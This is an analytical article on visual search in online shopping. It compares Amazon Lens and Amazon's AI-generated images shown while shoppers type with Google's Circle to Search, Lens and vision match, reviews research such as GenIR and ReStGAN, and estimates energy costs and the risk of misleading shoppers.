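Searching with the whole photo ranks the white sofa first, although the room has no white sofa, because the encoder has mixed the lamp's colour with the sofa's shape. The lamp ranks last, even though the shop sells exactly that lamp. Circling the sofa brings the beige sofa to the top, and circling the lamp finds the lamp. A real room also has a rug, cushions and walls, which the encoder would mix in too.

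Circling can also remove useful information. A round white lampshade, seen without its stand, may look like a paper lantern or a ball. The shopper can enlarge the box to include the stand, but it will then include more of the room too.

### Google's feature of the same name

Amazon has also called this feature "Circle to Search", the same name as an Android feature that Google launched earlier, in January 2024. Google's version works on whatever is on the screen. According to Engadget's *Google's Circle to Search can now identify multiple objects in an image*, users can start it from almost anywhere on the phone by holding down the home button and then circling some text or part of an image. Someone who notices a chair in a video can circle it right there, while with Amazon Lens she would take a screenshot, upload it to the shopping app and then circle the chair.

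Amazon offers a shorter route called "Find on Amazon". While browsing the web or social media, the shopper taps the share button and chooses Amazon, and the shopping app opens a page of similar products. Google's method is more limited on iPhones. Blair and Sexton (2025) announced in *Use Lens to search your screen while you browse on iOS* that iPhone owners could select and search what was on the screen, but only within Chrome or the Google app.

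Amazon Lens looks for products in Amazon's store, while Google's users also ask about many other things. *See the whole picture and find the look with Circle to Search* (Kharbanda, 2026) gives the example of asking where a hiking trail is.

In February 2026, Google extended Circle to Search from one object to several at a time. 9to5Google's *Google upgrades Circle to Search with Gemini 3 for multi-search* (2026) gives the example of a user who circles a group of fish in a travel photo and asks what they are and how they live together. McHugh-Johnson's *Ask a Techspert* (2026) gives a shopping example, using the feature on a photo of a styled living room to find out where everything in it came from. For outfits, Google calls the feature "Find the Look". PPC Land (2026) reported that in late April it was available on the Pixel 10 series and the Samsung Galaxy S26.

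Google's system first splits the picture into its parts. In the example above, it would search for the sofa and the lamp separately, so their colours would not mix. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Circle to Search Looks At The Whole Image* adds that the system seems to use what lies outside the circle, which could help with the lampshade. Amazon has not announced anything similar for uploaded photos, although Lens Live picks out the main objects in the camera's view.

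### Google Lens and Pinterest Lens

Google Lens is the closest rival to Amazon's camera search. Since October 2024, Google Lens has included reviews, price comparisons and places to buy in its product results, according to the technology news site The Decoder. This suits shoppers looking for the lowest price, while Amazon Lens suits those who have already decided to buy from Amazon, since they can add the item to their cart from the camera view.

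In 2025, PPC Land noted a second difference, which was that Amazon combined a camera with an assistant that answers questions. That difference has since narrowed, as Google's users can now ask questions about what they circle and open its virtual try-on tool for clothes from the same place.

Google's tools also have far more users. La Prairie, a product manager at Google, said in 2025 that more than 1.5 billion people used Google Lens each month and that they had made over 100 billion visual searches so far that year. Google reported that one in five Lens searches showed commercial intent, which would be more than 20 billion searches. Circle to Search was available on over 580 million Android devices in February 2026, up from more than 250 million the year before, though not every owner uses it.

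ETCentric also counts Pinterest Lens among the comparable tools. Pinterest is an app where people collect pictures of things like outfits and interiors. Someone who searches with a photo of a sofa gets similar pictures from Pinterest, some of which link to shops. This is more useful for finding ideas than for finding one particular sofa.

### Two shortcuts in Amazon's app

With "More like this", a shopper doesn't need her own picture. But as Amazon describes it, a customer who wants a similar dress with sleeves only taps the picture, which doesn't tell the app that she wants sleeves. The most similar dresses may well be sleeveless too, so she has to look through them for one with sleeves. Adding text to an image search would let her ask for them.

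iPhone users can add the Amazon Lens widget to their lock screen, alongside Amazon's widgets for text search and orders. In its March 2025 guide, Amazon wrote that customers could use these widgets without unlocking the phone. Amazon repeated most of that passage in its June 2026 post but said only that customers won't have to go through several apps.

### Growth in use, and the missing sales figures

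Amazon has published several figures on the use of its visual search:

| Date | What Amazon reported |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Visual searches worldwide up 70% in a year |
| March 2025 | Tens of millions of Lens customers a month, up more than 50% in a year; photo searches more than doubled in a year |
| November 2025 | Photo searches more than doubled since 2023; engagement with Lens up 13% after the launch of Lens Live |
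| February 2026 | Customers using Lens 45% more than a year earlier |

The last figure comes from Amazon's results for the fourth quarter of 2025, where the company described the adoption of Lens as strong (Amazon, 2026). The 45% increase could be in customers, searches or something else. This seems to be the newest figure. Amazon (2026) gave none for Lens in its results for the second quarter of 2026. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) covered the third-quarter earnings call and reported figures for Alexa for Shopping but none for Lens.

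These numbers all point to growth, but they can't be combined into one trend because they measure different things. All except the monthly customer figure are percentages given without a baseline. The 13% is particularly hard to interpret because Lens Live shows products as soon as the camera opens, so people may swipe through matches they never asked for, and Amazon may count this as engagement.

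None of the figures show whether visual search leads people to buy more. A customer who photographs a vase three times before giving up adds three searches to the total but buys nothing. Another might find the vase at once but would have bought it anyway by typing "blue ribbed vase", so that search doesn't add a sale either.

Amazon publishes sales figures for its shopping assistant but does not separately report the sales that may begin in Lens Live. In February 2026 it credited Rufus with nearly $12 billion in additional annualized sales. In October, chief executive Andy Jassy said US customers using Alexa for Shopping were spending 50% more per order than those who didn't, though that doesn't show that the assistant caused the difference. An A/B test of Lens Live could measure its effect on purchases, but Amazon's researchers reported only clicks in the visual search tests they published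 in 2024.

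## The case for generating images while a shopper types

Amazon's June post gives examples and not a step-by-step argument, but the reasoning behind them is fairly clear. It depends on three premises:

1. Shoppers often know what an item looks like but not the word sellers use for it.
2. Recognising the right look in a picture is easier than thinking of the right word.
3. A picture the shopper has chosen makes a better search query than the words she typed.

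If all three hold, showing pictures while people type should lead more of them to products they want. But a shop could accept that people struggle to describe what they want and that pictures are easy to recognise, and still show catalogue photos, so the case for generating images depends heavily on how well the generated images work as queries.

### How often shoppers lack the word

The closest thing to a measurement comes from Google, which built a similar feature before Amazon did. In *Use AI to find exactly the right clothes*, Rincon (2025) reported that more than half of shoppers had struggled to find a specific item of clothing they had in mind. Ipsos conducted the survey for Google in February 2025, questioning 2,003 online consumers in the US.

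That figure covers more than the vocabulary gap. A shopper may fail to find a dress because she doesn't know the word "midi", because nobody makes the dress, or because shops have sold out of her size. Someone who struggled once also counts the same as someone who struggles every week.

Google has also pointed to the length of searches. In *New ways generative AI can help you find holiday gifts*, Black (2023) reported that 20% of US apparel searches on Google had five words or more, and took this as a sign that shoppers often have something very specific in mind. A shopper who doesn't know the term "cowl neck" needs more words to describe one, but long searches can also come from shoppers who know exactly what the item is called, as in "Nike running shorts men's large".

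Some shoppers use a different word than the seller does. Google gives the example of a garment that one person calls "boxy" and another calls "oversized". This mismatch is harder to notice because the search still returns plenty of clothes, and the shopper may never learn that another word would have found better ones.

Photo searches offer indirect evidence for generating images as shoppers type. *Visual Search at eBay* (2017) calls photo search invaluable when a product is hard to describe precisely in words, and reports that the number of shopping trips starting with a photo had doubled since eBay launched a test version of its shopping chatbot. But people also photograph things they could easily name, because it saves typing.

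Better text search has probably narrowed the gap since then. A search that compares embeddings can place "draped collar" close to "cowl neck" even though the phrases share no words. Amazon's researchers added an encoder for customers' typed searches for this reason. If it works well, the shopper in Amazon's example finds her shirt without a generated image. Amazon has not published how often such descriptions still fail, which would be the most important evidence for its argument.

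### Choosing by eye

Psychologists distinguish between recall (producing something from memory) and recognition (judging whether something in front of you is the right one). People are generally better at recognition, which is why multiple-choice questions tend to be easier than fill-in-the-blank ones. A shopper has to recall the term "cowl neck" to type it, but only has to recognize the collar to pick it from four images.

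The comparison is imperfect because people in memory experiments usually have to recognise something they have seen before. A shopper compares a new picture with an idea that may be vague, and seeing the picture may change the idea.

*GenQuery* (Son, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested generated images in search with designers looking for ideas rather than with shoppers. The team first watched eight designers use Pinterest. All eight began with vague searches such as "landing page design" and added one keyword at a time, because they didn't know how to describe what they wanted. When they found a picture that came close, they clicked on it to see similar ones, but they couldn't specify which aspect of it they liked, such as its colour or layout.

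The researchers then built a search tool that suggested more specific versions of a vague text search and let designers change part of a picture, either to resemble another picture or by using keywords. An AI model made the changes, and designers could use the altered picture as their next query. Sixteen designers used both this tool and a Pinterest-like one without these features to collect ideas for a hiking club poster and an architecture exhibition poster.

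With the new tool, the designers made 71.2% fewer text searches and felt they could express what they wanted more accurately. They used a generated image in 34.4% of their image searches and an existing picture in the rest. The generated images were useful, since 35.8% of the designs they saved came from searches that used one.

This supports the idea that people find it easier to work with pictures than with words, at least for this kind of task. It is weaker evidence about finding a particular shirt. A poster idea has no single right answer, and the designers welcomed unpredictable results because they led to more varied ideas. A shopper who wants a draped collar would find such results less useful. The designers also edited pictures in detail, whereas Amazon has described only typing and tapping.

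Son and colleagues argue that a generated image's quality matters less when the image is only a query, because the user ends up with something real that resembles it. This applies directly to Amazon, where an image of a blouse with an impossible seam can still lead to good blouses. The argument holds as long as shoppers treat the image as a step in the search and don't get attached to it.

### What a tap tells the shop

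The image model guesses any detail the shopper hasn't typed, such as sleeve length. Her tap on an image adds new information because it shows which guess she prefers.

In information theory, a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A shopper who taps one of k images gives the shop at most log₂(k) bits, or 2 bits when there are four images. Each bit can halve the number of candidates. If 4,000 shirts fit the shopper's words and each of the four images resembles a different quarter of them, a tap leaves about 1,000.

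Getting from 4,000 shirts to 10 would take log₂(400), or about 8.6 bits, which means at least five such taps. Several things can also make a single tap worth less than 2 bits:

- The images may not be equally popular. If 70% of shoppers would choose the first image and 10% each of the others, a tap carries about 1.36 bits on average, equivalent to cutting 4,000 shirts to about 1,560.
- The images may differ in ways that don't matter. If all four show the same white shirt against different backgrounds, the choice says nothing useful about shirts.
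- The shopper may choose for a reason the system misreads. She may tap a blue shirt because of its collar, and the app may then show her blue shirts.

A well-chosen word can narrow the search more than tapping an image. If one shirt in 50 has a cowl neck, typing "cowl neck" cuts 4,000 shirts to 80, which provides about 5.6 bits of information. Tapping an image helps most when the shopper can't come up with that word and the images happen to show different collars.

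Even a single bit of information can be useful if it resolves the right ambiguity. Kellett (2026), in *Celebrating 25 years of visual search innovation*, recalls a 2009 Google feature that let someone who searched for "bow" click on a hair bow or a bow and arrow to see more of the same. That feature used existing pictures, but the limit of log₂(k) bits applies to them too.

A generated image might still improve a search without adding any information about the shopper, by turning her words into a picture. "Shirt with a draped collar" describes a cowl neck, but a text search may fail to match it to a listing that says "cowl neck". An image model that has learned what draped collars look like can generate a picture from the description, and the shop can compare that picture with its catalogue photos. Experiments would have to show whether this works better than searching directly with the same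 words.

### The GenIR experiment

The most relevant experiment comes from Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenIR*. They studied how to find an image that a person has in mind but cannot show to the search system. Their method repeats a loop:

1. The user describes the image in words.
2. A text-to-image model generates a picture from the description.
3. The system finds the stored images whose embeddings are closest to the picture's.
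4. The user looks at the generated picture, notices how it differs from the image in mind, and rewrites the description.

In one example, the target was a photo of a man with a giraffe. The first generated picture showed two giraffes. By the third round, the description included a giraffe's head near a man's face, and later versions added his glasses and orange shirt.

In the main tests, Gemma 3, a Google AI model that reads both pictures and text, took the place of human users. It was shown the target photo, wrote a description of it, and revised the description after comparing each generated picture with the target. The researchers measured Hits@10, the share of searches in which the target was among the first ten results.

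They ran the largest set of comparisons on MSCOCO, a public collection of everyday photos, searching among 50,000 of them:

| Method | First query | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenIR, searching with the generated picture | 89.7% | 96.9% | 98.0% |
| GenIR's descriptions, searched as text | 74.5% | 88.8% | 92.3% |
| ChatIR, an older question-and-answer system | 60.6% | 72.1% | 73.6% |
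| Question-and-answer system using Gemma 3 | not given | 90.0% | about 92% |
| User sees the best-matching real photo each round | not given | 90.7% | about 92% |

GenIR leads ChatIR by 24 percentage points after ten rounds, but much of that gap reflects ChatIR's age. When the researchers had Gemma 3 ask and answer the questions, the gap fell to about 6 points. Generated images still did better in this fairer comparison, with GenIR missing about 2% of targets and the newer question-and-answer system about 8%.

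Most of GenIR's advantage appears to come from using the generated picture as the query, although Yang and colleagues credit the feedback that users get from seeing it. GenIR was already ahead at the first query, before any feedback. When the researchers searched with GenIR's descriptions as text, the results were about as good as those of the Gemma 3 question-and-answer system, so seeing the pictures did not seem to help the simulated user write better descriptions than answering questions did.

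At the first query, searching with the generated picture found the target 15 points more often than searching with the words it came from. This helps Amazon's case, because a shopper who taps one image and never refines her search could still benefit. Yang and colleagues accept that generating a picture adds no information to those words, so the gain must come from how well the system uses them. Their encoder, BLIP-2, may be better at comparing pictures with pictures than with text, and a shop with a stronger text encoder might see a smaller gain.

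The advantage held for all five image models the team tried. After five rounds, scores ranged from 94.6% to 96.9%, all above the best result without generated images.

GenIR also outperformed the other methods on three more collections. On 70,000 face portraits, it found the target in 70% of searches, against 52% for the next best method. On about 32,000 photos of people's activities, it led by 8 to 15 points. The collection closest to Amazon's business contained more than a million clothing images in 12,000 narrow categories, and there GenIR's success rate was 73%, against 50% for the next best method. GenIR may help more with clothes than with everyday scenes because clothes differ in small details of cut and pattern that are hard to put into words.

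The researchers also had one annotator compare 100 generated pictures with their targets, and the annotator judged 86 of them useful for improving the description. All the pictures came from the ninth round, when the descriptions had already improved a great deal, whereas a shopper sees the earliest attempts. The annotator also didn't search for anything, so the 86% is one person's opinion of the pictures, not a success rate for searches.

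### From simulated users to shoppers

The experiment leaves out the vocabulary gap. Gemma 3, the simulated user, was trained on a vast amount of text that very probably included the terms "cowl neck" and "rattan", while Amazon's feature is for people who don't know such terms. A fairer test would forbid the simulated user from naming styles and materials, so that it had to write "woven side panels" instead.

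The simulated user also wrote far more than shoppers do. Yang and colleagues describe its first queries as wordy and full of unnecessary detail. According to Google, 80% of apparel searches have four words or fewer. A long description specifies most of what the image will show, but with a short one the image model has to make up the colour, fabric and cut, and the search then treats these details as if the shopper had asked for them.

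The earlier sofa example shows the effect. Suppose a shopper types "three-seat sofa", doesn't care about the colour, and taps a generated image of a beige one because she likes its shape. If the image has the embedding from that example, the shop will show her a beige sofa of a different shape before the same sofa in white. Her words alone would not have favoured beige. Amazon could reduce this problem by combining the image with the typed words, or by showing the sofa in several colours.

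Another difference is that every target in GenIR was in the database, whereas shoppers may want something nobody sells. The system will still return the nearest products, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would be close enough. The simulated user also had one fixed image in view throughout, and the study deliberately excluded people exploring without a definite target. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real users often start with a partial or fuzzy idea, which may change as they search.

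The test was harder than shopping in one respect, because it counted only the exact target as a success, while a shopper may be happy with any of several similar shirts. GenIR's 73% on clothing could therefore understate how often a search would find something suitable.

Speed is an obstacle. A round of GenIR took 12 to 27 seconds, depending on the image model, compared with 2 seconds for the question-and-answer system. The researchers generated large pictures on four workstation graphics cards. Amazon needs only small pictures and has far more computing power, but it has to show them before the shopper finishes typing. A faster model may follow the shopper's words less closely, and pictures made in advance may fit only common descriptions.

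GenIR generated only one picture per round, so it tested the translation of words into a picture but not the value of letting users tap one of several. Amazon's feature does let shoppers similarly refine a search, for example by adding the word "round" after seeing a square rug.

### Amazon's own prototype from 2020

Amazon researchers worked on nearly the same idea six years before the launch. In *ReStGAN*, Surya, Setlur and colleagues (2020) built a model that generated pictures of clothes as a shopper added words to a search. Their example starts with "black women's pants", then adds "petite" and "capri". VentureBeat's *Amazon's AI generates images of clothing to match text queries* (2020) explained that the pictures would adjust with each new word.

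Surya and colleagues suggested that generated images could help shoppers find unusual items that would not otherwise rank near the top, a reason Amazon's 2026 post does not give. Shops often rank products by how many earlier customers clicked on or bought them, but clothes come in so many styles and colours that most combinations attract few customers and leave little data for ranking.

The main technical problem was keeping the images consistent. Earlier image models treated each version of a search as new, so adding "capri" could change the colour of the trousers. The researchers used a network that carries information from one step to the next. They also handled colour separately, because the usual ways of turning words into numbers do not place similar colours close together. They trained the model on 32,967 pictures of trousers, shorts and jeans.

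The team's pictures were much better than those from StackGAN, the model it had started from. A score measuring the difference between generated and real pictures fell from 129.5 to 18.7. But no shopper tried the system, and the team did not use the pictures to search for products. The researchers also assembled artificial searches from product descriptions instead of using real ones.

The purpose of the pictures has also changed. In 2020, according to TFiR's *Amazon's new AI could be a great visual guide for shoppers*, the idea was that shoppers would use them as a guide while refining a text query. The search itself would still use the text. In the 2026 feature, shoppers can tap a picture to search with it directly, a use that GenIR's results support more strongly.

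### Google's earlier versions

Google brought the idea to shoppers first. In November 2023, Black announced that people in the US who had signed up for Google's experimental AI search would be able to generate pictures of clothes. Someone looking for a "colorful patterned puffer jacket" would tap "Generate images" to see several realistic pictures, and could replace "patterned" with "metallic" to get new ones. Below the chosen picture, Google would show similar products from its index of more than 35 billion listings. The test was due to begin on phones that December.

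In March 2025, Google opened the feature to all mobile users in the US under the name "vision match". Shoppers could reach it by scrolling down to a "Can't find it? Create it" prompt or by tapping the "Create & shop" button in the Shopping tab. Engadget's *Google stuffs even more AI tools into online shopping* called it "googling it with extra steps", but also described the pictures as a bridge between the shopper's words and the products.

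Google offered to generate pictures after a search, to people who had probably not found what they wanted, while Amazon shows them as shoppers type, even to those who know the right term. Google's approach better fits the argument that shoppers lack the right words, and it produces fewer unneeded pictures. But Amazon's approach reaches shoppers who would never scroll down to a prompt, or who don't realise that their words are the problem.

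It is unclear whether vision match still exists. In July 2025, Buckley announced in *Try on styles with AI, jump on great prices and more* that it would generate ideas for outfits and rooms in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, starting that autumn. On 30 September, Google launched visual shopping results in AI Mode for people who find it hard to describe what they want. But the announcement, *AI Mode can now help you search and explore visually* (Stein and Rincon, 2025), does not mention generating pictures. Each picture in the results has a link, which leads to the picture's source according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Mode Gets Visual + Conversational Image Search*. A Google spokesperson told the publication that the system does not explicitly separate real photos from AI-generated ones, so some of the results may be generated, but they are not made to fit the shopper's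 words.

Google may have decided that existing pictures serve the same purpose, or it may have kept vision match as a separate tool. Kellett's July 2026 list of Google's visual search milestones includes the AI Mode results but not vision match. The list also leaves out Google's virtual try-on tool for clothes, so an omission doesn't mean that Google has closed a feature.

Google does not appear to have published any results for vision match, such as how many people used it or whether they bought more. Two and a half years of trials at Google, from late 2023 to the launch of Amazon's feature, therefore seem to have produced no public evidence for or against the idea. Google did report a result for virtual try-on. In the 2023 post that introduced generated images, Black wrote that products with the try-on option had received "significantly higher-quality interactions" from shoppers.

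Amazon has published no results for its generated images. The click-through gains it reported in 2024 came from searches with photos, so they don't show that starting a search from a generated image works better than starting from the shopper's own words.

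## The case for showing photographs of real products

Amazon could let shoppers choose by eye without generating images, because it already has photos of the hundreds of millions of products it sells. Ben Schoon made this argument in 9to5Google on launch day. He agreed that connecting what shoppers imagine with what exists was a good idea, but he thought Amazon should use AI to look through its real product photos and show those during a search.

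Other technology writers objected to the invented products. Sarah Perez of TechCrunch called it "somewhat bananas" for a retailer to use them to guide people to search results, as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon launches real-time AI images as you type in the search bar*. In Android Central's *It's hard to make sense of Amazon's AI-generated images while you search*, Diaz (2026) found it odd that seeing nonexistent products should help people find real ones.

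A catalogue photo can do most of what a generated image does in this feature. When a shopper taps one of four images, the shop gets at most 2 bits of information, whether the images are photos or generated. A draped collar is as easy to recognise on a real shirt as on an invented one. The real shirt is also for sale, so a shopper who taps it has already found a product she likes the look of.

A real product also has a listing, which gives the shop more information than the picture shows. In 2017, eBay used this information for a "more like this" button in its shopping chatbot. According to *Visual Search at eBay*, the system searched with the photo of the chosen item and used the category and other details from its listing to guide the search. Engagement with the button rose 65% after its launch, although some of the increase may have come from more people trying a new chatbot. A generated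 image has no listing, so the shop can use only the picture and the shopper's words.

To show a photo of a shirt with a cowl neck, the shop first has to find one from the words "shirt with a draped collar", which is the search that was failing, but it only has to find one. Suppose a fifth of the shirts that come up have the right collar, and the app shows eight of them at random. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. With four photos it is 59%. A results page with four wrong shirts out of five would be annoying, but it would usually be good enough as a set of pictures to choose from. If the search finds no cowl necks at all, photos won't work, but a generated image could still help.

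The GenIR experiment offers some evidence against photos, since its simulated users did worse when they saw the best-matching real photo in each round instead of a generated picture. However, they saw only one photo at a time, while a shopper could choose among several.

### Visual Suggestions

Schoon's proposal resembles Visual Suggestions, an existing Amazon tool that uses pictures to help shoppers narrow a broad search. In 2024, the pictures for "flannel shirt" had labels such as "long sleeve" and "checkered", according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon sees a 70% increase in visual searches* (2024).

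Amazon calls these pictures "descriptive visual filters", which suggests that a tap on "checkered" works much like adding that word to the search. Under Schoon's proposal, a tap could instead start a search for products that look like a particular shirt.

Amazon has not said whether the pictures in Visual Suggestions are catalogue photos. Retail Dive wrote in 2024 that the feature displays products similar to the search term, and PPC Land also linked it with real products, but a filter can lead to real products even if its picture is AI-generated. Amazon's June post describes the new search bar images and the style collages as AI-generated but does not use the term for Visual Suggestions, so photographs seem more likely. They could come from current listings, or Amazon could have chosen one photo to represent all checkered shirts.

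The labels may help shoppers more than the pictures do. Someone who sees "cowl neck" under a picture of a draped collar learns a term she can use in any shop. This only works if Amazon already has a category for cowl necks and offers it to someone who hasn't typed the term. All of Amazon's published examples start from a broad search like "flannel shirt", so it is unclear how the tool responds to a description like "draped collar".

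### Searching for a blue gingham dress

With generated images, a shopper who searches for "blue gingham dress" sees a row of dresses that don't exist, as Landes described in *Fake AI Product Photos Are Now Your Amazon Shopping Search Results*. The text-to-image model generated their necklines, sleeves and lengths.

With photos, the app would first find blue gingham dresses for sale and then pick a few that look clearly different. It could start with the best match and keep adding the dress least similar to those already chosen. The shopper might see a sleeveless midi dress, a short one with puff sleeves, a shirt dress and a long one with a square neck. If she tapped the shirt dress, the results would show it first, followed by similar ones.

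Photos suit a search for a gingham dress better than generated images do. Sellers use the word "gingham", so a text search should find plenty of dresses. Suppose the shop sells 600, in four necklines, three sleeve lengths and three skirt lengths. If they are spread evenly, each of the 36 combinations has about 17 dresses, so the app could find a photo for almost any of them. But if a shopper also wants a bow at the back, and only one dress in 20 has one, the average falls below one dress per combination. A model could still draw the dress she wants, but the shop might not sell anything like it.

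### What a generated image can add

An advantage of generated images is that they can vary one feature at a time. Photos of two real dresses usually differ in cut, fabric, lighting and the model's pose, so the shop can't be sure why a shopper tapped one of them. If four generated dresses were identical except for their sleeves, the shop would know she chose by the sleeves. Amazon has not said that its images work this way. Pictures generated separately from the same words tend to differ in many respects, and in 2020 Amazon's researchers needed a special network just to keep a pair of trousers the same colour as the search changed.

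A generated image can also show a combination that no single photo shows, such as a rattan sofa with dark green cushions and nothing else in the room. This is most useful to people looking for ideas. *From Pixels to Purchase* (2026) reports that Wayfair, an online shop for home goods, uses AI-generated scenes as queries to bring up an endless scroll of scenes in a related style. But a shopper who needs a sofa eventually has to see one she can buy.

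Generated images also favour no seller. If Amazon picked four photos out of 600, four sellers would get a prominent place under the search bar and the others would get nothing. But Amazon could rotate the photos to spread this benefit. And a generated image is neutral only until the shopper taps it, because the next page ranks real products.

### Searching with words and generated images together

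Khan, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Category-level Text-to-Image Retrieval Improved*, tested whether generated images improve a search that starts from words. The aim was to find every picture of a category, such as all the pictures of a kind of flower. The system works as follows:

1. A text-to-image model generates five pictures from the category's name.
2. DINOv2, an encoder that specialises in comparing pictures with pictures, turns each of them into an embedding.
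3. A small network combines the five embeddings into one, giving some pictures more weight than others.
4. The system compares the result with each stored picture. Separately, it compares the typed words with each stored picture, using an encoder that handles both text and images.
5. It combines the two similarities into one score:

score = (1 − λ) × similarity to the words + λ × similarity to the generated images

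The system learned the weight λ, along with the network in step 3, from about 390,000 generated pictures of categories that did not appear in the tests.

They measured success by mean average precision. For one search, this takes the share of correct pictures among the results down to each correct one, and averages these shares. If the only two correct pictures come first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average is 0.75, or 75 on a scale of 100. The table gives averages over 15 collections of pictures for two text-and-image encoders, CLIP and the newer SigLIP:

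| Search | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Category name, words alone | 62.7 | 70.3 |
| Category name, words and generated images | 67.9 | 72.9 |
| Description without the name, words alone | 37.2 | 44.6 |
| Description without the name, words and generated images | 43.6 | 48.2 |

Adding generated images helped both encoders, but the better encoder gained only half as much from them when it had the category name. One generated image was nearly as good as five, with a score of 67.1 for CLIP.

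Searching with the generated images alone scored 53.7, worse than searching with the words alone. In GenIR, searching with a generated picture worked better than searching with its description. The length of the queries may explain the difference. GenIR's simulated user described one scene at length, while a category name gives almost no detail, and five pictures of dogs can't represent every kind of dog. Most shopping searches are short too, so Amazon would probably get better results by keeping the typed words in the search after a shopper taps an image.

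The test using descriptions comes closest to Amazon's reason for the feature, because Khan and colleagues designed it for people who can describe a thing but can't recall its name. An AI model wrote the descriptions, such as one of a flower with deep pink petals and a yellow centre for "pink primrose". Replacing the names with descriptions lowered CLIP's score by 25.5 points, and the generated images recovered 6.4 of them, about a quarter. For SigLIP, they recovered about a seventh of the loss. Teaching people the right word would therefore have helped much more than generating images from their descriptions, which is an argument for labels like those in Visual Suggestions.

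The results also varied by subject. The generated images raised SigLIP's score from 49.9 to 54.6 on a collection of textures such as "dotted" and "lacelike". The score fell from 89.2 to 88.2 on car models and from 45.6 to 44.1 on aircraft models. A generated image can also do harm by leaving out an important feature. Hammerhead sharks were among the categories with the largest losses because the model failed to draw the hammer-shaped head. Similarly, a generated image of a shirt without the draped collar would lead a shopper to the wrong shirts.

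To see how much better the pictures could be, the researchers replaced the generated images with real photos of the same categories. When they searched with pictures alone, the real photos did about 11.6% better. This supports Schoon's proposal, but the photos came from collections that were already sorted by category. A shop has only the shopper's words and would have to find suitable photos before she could choose one. The generated images also came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a 2022 model, and current models may have narrowed the gap.

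None of the study's 15 collections is a shopping catalogue. They include pets, food, satellite images and scenes from videos, and a result counts as correct if it belongs to the right category. By that standard, any gingham dress would be a correct result for "gingham dress", whatever its cut, size or price. Every category also had matching pictures, whereas a shop may not sell what the shopper describes. Since no people took part, the study does not show whether shoppers choose better from photos or from generated images.

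### The energy used by one search

Schoon also called the feature "wildly wasteful" in its use of AI resources. Amazon has not published the feature's energy use, but researchers have measured how much electricity other image models need.

Bertazzini, Albisani and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of an Image*, measured the energy used by 17 image-generation models on a workstation. Typical use ranged from 0.086 to 4.08 watt-hours (Wh) per picture, depending on the model. Longer descriptions did not significantly change energy use, and the models that produced the best pictures did not always use the most energy.

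The energy needed to make an image depends on the settings as well as the model. Image models usually start from random noise and clean it up in steps, each of which takes about the same amount of computing. *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models* (Iyengar, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that one large model, Qwen-Image, used 0.051 Wh for a small picture made in 10 steps and 3.58 Wh for a large, high-quality one made in 50. Amazon needs only small pictures under a search bar, so its energy use per image is probably closer to the lower figure.

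The energy for a four-word search such as "blue gingham summer dress" can be estimated from four assumptions:

1. The app makes new pictures after every word, so four times.
2. It makes four pictures each time, or 16 in all.
3. Each picture takes 0.19 Wh on the graphics chip. This is the figure for SD-Turbo, a fast model, on the AI Energy Score, a public leaderboard of AI models' energy use.
4. The chips account for 60% of the data centre's electricity. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, give a range of 50–70%.

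The search then uses 16 × 0.19 ÷ 0.6, or about 5.1 Wh, enough to run a 10-watt LED bulb for half an hour. The choice of model changes the result a great deal:

| Model | Wh per picture | Wh per search, whole data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, small picture, 10 steps | 0.051 | 1.4 |
| SD-Turbo | 0.19 | 5.1 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 1.64 | 43.7 |

These estimates may be too high because the measurements for all three models come from tests that made one picture at a time. Chung and colleagues warn that this leaves the chip underused and inflates the energy per request, and Amazon could process many shoppers' pictures together. But the estimates leave out the energy used to train the model, and shoppers who correct or rephrase their search terms would trigger more pictures.

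For one shopper, 5.1 Wh of electricity costs only about a twentieth of a cent at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chips would cost Amazon more. A 700-watt chip takes about one second to use 0.19 Wh, so at a rental price of $3 an hour, 16 pictures would cost about 1.3 cents. Total electricity use could still be large. If shoppers made 100 million such searches a day, a number chosen only for illustration, the feature would need about 21 megawatts around the clock.

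Showing photos would use far less energy. The shop has already stored the photos and their embeddings, so the main extra work is turning the typed words into an embedding. The most demanding text encoder on the AI Energy Score leaderboard uses 5.2 Wh per 1,000 texts. Running it after each of the four words takes about 0.02 Wh on the chip, while generating 16 pictures takes about 3 Wh, roughly 145 times as much. These figures exclude the catalogue search that the photo design also needs after each word. Even so, it is reasonable to call the generated pictures wasteful whenever photos would have served the shopper equally well.

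### How much stored images would save

Amazon could avoid much of this energy use by reusing stored images, if it doesn't already. The saving depends on how often shoppers' words repeat, for which there seem to be no published figures. Short phrases must repeat more often than long ones, since everyone who types "blue gingham summer dress" first types "blue" and "blue gingham". The shares in this example are invented:

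| Words typed so far | Searches with stored pictures | New pictures per search |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 0.04 |
| Two | 90% | 0.4 |
| Three | 60% | 1.6 |
| Four | 20% | 3.2 |
| Total | | 5.24 |

The average search would need about 5 new pictures instead of 16. Its energy use would fall by 67%, from 5.1 to 1.7 Wh. If the app waited until the shopper stopped typing, it would make only one set of four pictures, a saving of 75% without any storage. But the shopper would no longer see the pictures change with each word.

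Filling the store of pictures would take little energy. Generating four pictures for each of a million common phrases would use about 1.3 megawatt-hours, the same amount of energy as 250,000 searches that each generate new pictures. At 20 kilobytes per picture, they would take up 80 gigabytes.

However, Amazon often has plenty of real products to show for common searches. Generated images are more useful for unusual descriptions, which are the least likely to have stored pictures. Amazon could therefore show catalogue photos when a text search finds close matches and generate images only when it doesn't, which would be similar to Google's vision match.

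## Whether the generated images mislead shoppers

Ben Schoon also objected in 9to5Google that the generated images were "sure to confuse customers" who then looked for the pictured product. His objection combines two predictions, that shoppers will mistake a generated image for a product on sale and that the real products will disappoint them even if they know a model made the image. A clearer label could prevent the mistake but would do much less about the disappointment.

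### The labels and Amazon's reply

The day after the launch, PPC Land wrote that the labelling did not make the images' artificial origin "unmistakable to a casual user mid-search". EcomCrew's *Amazon Adds AI-Generated Product Images to Search, Raising Questions About Consumer Trust* explained that this might matter more at Amazon than elsewhere because its customers have learned over two decades to treat every picture in its app as a photo of something they can buy.

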